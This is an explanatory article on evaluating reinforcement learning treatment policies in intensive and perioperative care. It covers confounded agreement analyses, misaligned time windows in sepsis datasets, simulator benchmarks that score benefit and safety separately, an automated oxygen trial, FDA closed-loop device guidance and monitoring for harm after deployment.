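Researchers can compare any recorded outcome, including one the reward omitted, between patients whose treatment resembled the policy's and patients whose treatment did not. But these comparisons can be confounded, like the agreement scores in the pain-only sedation study.

*Development and validation of a reinforcement learning model for ventilation control* (2023) evaluated a policy that controls breathing support as patients wake from anesthesia, using both its estimated reward and how closely patients' actual ventilation agreed with its recommendations. The policy had a higher estimated reward than clinicians, and patients did worse the further their ventilation was from its recommendations. Close agreement and good outcomes can share a cause, since a patient who is waking normally is easier to ventilate and more likely to do well.

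VentPilot, a system published in October 2026 that recommends ventilator settings, has the same kind of support. According to Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026), its developers trained it on 3,002 adults and tested it on 283 more at a Seoul hospital and 1,011 at the Mayo Clinic. Patients whose care was closer to its advice had 5.0 more ventilator-free days in Seoul and 3.1 more at Mayo. Fitted Q-evaluation also favored VentPilot over clinicians, but it measured the difference in the study's own reward, not in days. Because nobody assigned patients to receive care that followed the advice, the extra days are not yet evidence of a benefit. Counting ventilator-free days would also not reveal delirium in a patient who was breathing without a ventilator.

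This limitation can be missing from headlines. CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* describes a learned rule for when to start vasopressin, a drug that raises blood pressure. The researchers used records of 14,453 patients with septic shock from 232 US hospitals. They did not randomize anyone to earlier treatment, so the headline's "reduced" is too strong.

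In *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (2019), Gottesman and colleagues advised readers to ask whether the program had all the information that influenced clinicians' decisions. They also warned that rewarding blood pressure alone could lead a policy to give harmful doses of vasopressors. An evaluation that uses the same records and reward as training can miss both problems.

Auditors can also test how the policy responds to danger signs, as Ren and Liao did with lactate. They don't have to estimate what would have happened to any patient, but they do have to know which response would be wrong.

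### When the data put the effect before the cause

Choosing outcomes carefully won't help if the records misstate the order of events. In a 2026 paper in *npj Digital Medicine*, Shengpu Tang and colleagues found this error in 80% of the sepsis reinforcement learning studies they examined, including their own earlier work.

According to Emory University, where Tang works, researchers divide each stay into windows of equal length, often four hours. They summarize the patient's condition over each window and pair that summary with the treatment given in the window. But the summary is complete only when the window ends, after clinicians have chosen the treatment.

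Suppose a patient with sepsis has an average blood pressure of 52 mmHg between 4:00 and 8:00. A doctor starts a vasopressor at 8:30, and the average from 8:00 to noon is 70. A misaligned dataset pairs the vasopressor with 70, as if the doctor had seen a pressure of 70 and decided to raise it. A policy trained on these data may learn to give the drug to patients who don't need it.

The remedy is to shift the treatments by one window, so that the dose given after 8:00 is paired with the pressure of 52. *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* (2025) used this approach, dividing stays into days starting at 6 a.m., just before most ward rounds, and assuming that each day's treatment depended on the patient's condition the day before.

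In simulations based on clinical data, Tang and colleagues found that policies trained on misaligned data would overtreat or undertreat patients in nearly half of all states. These policies did not change simulated mortality, while correcting the alignment lowered it by 8–10%. That decrease depends on how well the simulation predicts real patients' responses, but the misalignment is an error however accurate the simulation is, because no doctor can act on a reading from later in the day.

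If the test data have the same misalignment, the evaluation will not reveal it. Misalignment can also hide harms that appear quickly. Suppose a nurse raises a propofol infusion at 9:00 and the patient's blood pressure falls by 9:30. In the misaligned data, the low pressure is part of the state in which the nurse chose the dose, so the program may learn that patients with low pressure receive more propofol, instead of learning that propofol lowered the pressure. A harm score that starts counting in the next window would miss the fall if the patient had recovered by then.

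Shifting the treatments does not restore what happened inside a window. If a patient deteriorates at 9:00 and a doctor responds at 10:00, the summary from before 8:00 does not include the deterioration that prompted the response. Shorter windows lose less of this information. In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2026) got the best and most stable results overall with steps of one or two hours instead of the usual four.

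Regular windows cause trouble even when the order is right. *The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) tested offline methods in a simple navigation task and a diabetes simulator. Training on data that researchers had forced into fixed intervals made the policies perform significantly worse when they had to act live. The paper suggests three reasons:

- The resampled data contain sequences of events that never happened to anyone.
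- The policy learns the wrong expectations about how long things take.
- Errors in unfamiliar situations build on each other.

*The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, a later account of the work, concludes that standard evaluation cannot detect this weakness if the evaluation data were resampled in the same way. The researchers could detect it only because they could run the policies in a simulator.

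### Scoring benefit and safety separately

In MedGym's sepsis test, Wang and colleagues measured benefit by a lower SOFA score and safety by the share of time with lactate below 4 mmol/L. The researchers trained policies for individual patients, for groups of similar patients and for everyone. Some policies acted at fixed intervals, while others could choose when to act next, which the table calls adaptive timing. These are averages for 70 simulated patients:

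| Policy trained for | Timing | SOFA over the whole run | SOFA at 96 hours | Time with safe lactate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One patient | Fixed | 6.41 | 5.63 | 97.46% |
| One patient | Adaptive | 6.20 | 5.87 | 95.99% |
| Similar patients | Fixed | 7.23 | 6.61 | 91.45% |
| Similar patients | Adaptive | 7.16 | 6.55 | 88.37% |
| Everyone | Fixed | 7.96 | 7.34 | 89.15% |
| Everyone | Adaptive | 7.45 | 7.28 | 89.40% |

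With individual policies, adaptive timing improved the average SOFA score by 0.21 points but reduced safe time by about 1.5 percentage points. In an evaluation based only on the average SOFA score, the less safe option would have ranked higher.

These differences are too small to support a conclusion about timing. The standard deviations between patients are about 1.8 SOFA points and 13 percentage points of safe time. If the two timings had been tested on separate groups of 70 patients, the standard errors of the differences would be about 0.30 and 2.2, both larger than the observed differences. Comparing each patient under both timings would be more precise, but Wang and colleagues do not report those paired differences. They do not claim statistical significance, and they trained each policy only once, so another training run might reverse the order.

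The spread in safe time can also reveal a few patients with prolonged high lactate whom the average alone would hide. An average of 97.46% with a standard deviation of 12.65 is roughly what you would get if 67 patients were safe all the time and three had high lactate for 60% of it.

In a second test, on simulated patients with low blood pressure, benefit and safety diverged much more clearly. Under a single policy trained for all patients, mean arterial pressure averaged 78 mmHg, within the target of 65 to 80, but it was at or above 65 only 52.7% of the time. Periods of high pressure had offset periods of dangerously low pressure in the average. The exact percentage is uncertain because there were only ten test patients, but the problem is too large to dismiss as noise.

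Separate scores for benefit and safety still cover only what the simulator models. MedGym doesn't model blood pressure in its simulated sepsis patients. The benchmark calculates the cardiovascular part of the SOFA score from the vasopressor dose, so withholding the drug immediately improves the score. In the simulator's basic equations, vasopressors also raise lactate, although a learned correction can change this. A policy could therefore leave a patient in shock untreated and still score well on both benefit and safety.

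### What a trial can find

In a trial, staff can notice harms that nobody thought to put in a reward, a dataset or a simulator. Randomization then helps show whether the treatment caused them.

SAVE-O2 AI, a trial of automated oxygen published in August 2026, illustrates the measurements this makes possible. A device adjusted the oxygen flow for about half of 300 patients at four US hospitals, and staff adjusted it for the rest. Despite the trial's name, the device probably does not use a learned policy. Critical Care Reviews (2026) describes its controller as trend-based. *Effect of Automated Oxygen Titration during Walking on Dyspnea and Endurance* describes an earlier version that followed a fixed rule, raising the flow when blood oxygen fell below 90% and lowering it when blood oxygen was above 91%.

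| Outcome | Automated | Adjusted by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Time with oxygen saturation of 90–96% | 85% | 63% |
| Time below 88% | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| Time above 96% | 9.2% | 29.1% |
| Respiratory failure | 14 of 152 | 11 of 148 |
| Death in hospital | 4 of 152 | 5 of 148 |

Most of the extra time in the target range came from avoiding too much oxygen. The trial found no clear benefit in the outcomes patients would care about most, and it was too small to rule out harm. The confidence interval for respiratory failure runs from a 37% lower hazard to a hazard more than three times as high.

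*CU Anschutz-Led Trial Finds AI System Improves Oxygen Delivery in Hospital Patients* (Kelley, 2026) reports no increase in serious adverse events. Neither group had any, but the true rate could still be about 2%, given that the trial had only 152 patients.

Every patient wore two oxygen sensors, one belonging to the device and one connected to the hospital's monitors. Automation added 28 percentage points of time in target when measured by the device's own sensor, but only 14 when measured by the hospital's. Judging the device only by the signal it was controlling would therefore have made the improvement look twice as large. A learned policy could produce a similar gap by exploiting errors in the measurement its reward uses.

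The trial also found a harm that time in target does not measure. After a poor sensor signal, the device raised one sleeping patient's oxygen flow to its maximum of 15 liters a minute, and the patient had a nosebleed. The investigators then required humidified oxygen at flows above 8 liters a minute. They could do this because someone had recorded the nosebleed and traced it to the device.

#### Advice on blood pressure during surgery

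A planned trial in Beijing will randomize 40 surgical patients at two hospitals to test a system that does use reinforcement learning. In one group, anesthesiologists will see the system's recommended doses of drugs that control blood pressure, but will make the final decisions themselves.

The trial's main outcome has changed since registration. In the August 2025 version, reproduced by Syfrah (2025), it was the percentage of time that blood pressure stayed in its target range, and adverse events during surgery were a secondary outcome. By April 2026, according to Tundra Space's *AI-Assisted Blood Pressure Control During Anesthesia*, the main outcome was the average difference between the recommended doses and the doses clinicians gave. The current plan also measures low blood pressure and time in range, and follows patients for 30 days.

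The new main outcome is a poor test of safety. If an anesthesiologist accepts every recommendation, the difference between the recommended and given doses is zero, whether the advice is good or bad. A policy that improved on clinicians would have to recommend different doses, which would count against it. The longer follow-up could reveal later harms, but in a group of only 20 patients, there is a 36% chance that none would have a complication that affects 5% of patients.

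Controlling blood pressure well might not help patients. The American College of Cardiology's *Complications After Noncardiac Surgery Not Improved With Personalized Perioperative BP Management* (2025) describes two large trials of blood pressure targets tailored to the patient. In a German trial of 1,142 people, 34% of those with individual targets had a serious complication or died within a week, compared with 31% under routine care. A Dutch trial stopped early after 3,247 patients because there was almost no chance of showing a benefit, and disability after six months was similar in both groups. These trials mostly tested higher targets, not more accurate control of an ordinary one, so they do not show that the Beijing system will fail, but they show why its trial needs to measure more than blood pressure.

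### What regulators ask

The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) covers devices that measure something in a patient's body and adjust treatment automatically. Its nonbinding guidance recommends that manufacturers consider effects of a treatment beyond the variable the device controls, such as anesthetics lowering blood pressure and opioids slowing breathing. A manufacturer following this guidance would have to explain how the propofol policy with a reward for RASS alone handled blood pressure.

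Under the guidance, manufacturers should also describe how a device's decisions differ from current care. If doctors normally examine the whole patient and the device uses one measurement, the manufacturer should identify that difference in its risk analysis. If one controller adjusts sedation and another adjusts blood pressure, the manufacturer should test how they affect each other. It should also consider how patients respond under worst-case conditions as well as normal ones.

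Some of the FDA's advice applies to the timing problems found in hospital records. If a clinical study adjusted an infusion once an hour and the device will adjust it more often, the FDA wants manufacturers to consider whether the faster schedule affects safety. The same question arises for a policy trained on four-hour steps and used every hour.

The guidance is less helpful for learned controllers. It calls for a description of the model, its training and how well the data represent the intended patients, but it is not meant to give specific recommendations on machine learning. It advises manufacturers to discuss their design and test plans with the agency. The definition also covers only automatic adjustment, so it would exclude a system like the one in Beijing, which leaves every dose to an anesthesiologist.

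### Watching for harm in use

Monitoring can catch harms that are common and appear quickly soon after a hospital starts using a policy. Suppose 3% of patients had low blood pressure under the old regimen, and the new policy raises this to 15%. If the hospital investigates when at least eight of the first 100 patients have low blood pressure, it will catch the problem about 99% of the time. If the rate is still 3%, the chance of a false alarm is about 1%.

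Sensor failures and clinicians' overrides are also worth recording. If staff often reject a dose for the same kind of patient, they may be seeing a danger that is missing from the policy's inputs. The FDA recommends collecting data during clinical studies on faults and how users respond to them. SAVE-O2 AI did not report how often clinicians overrode the device, although its investigators had planned to analyze how closely staff followed the assigned treatment.

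People may also become worse at noticing problems once a machine adjusts the dose. The FDA warns of automation bias, where users trust a system without checking it, and of staff losing track of the patient's condition. A hospital that relies on nurses to report unexpected harm should not assume they will watch as closely as before. Scheduled checks, such as a delirium assessment for every patient, are less vulnerable to reduced attention than voluntary reports.

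Detecting slow harms requires longer follow-up and a comparison group. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in deaths as large as the one in NICE-SUGAR, a hospital would need about 4,500 patients on the new policy and as many on the old one. If it switched everyone at once and compared deaths before and after, the increase could be hidden if patients after the switch were slightly healthier. Introducing the policy in randomly chosen units first would keep a comparison group, though reaching those numbers might take many hospitals.
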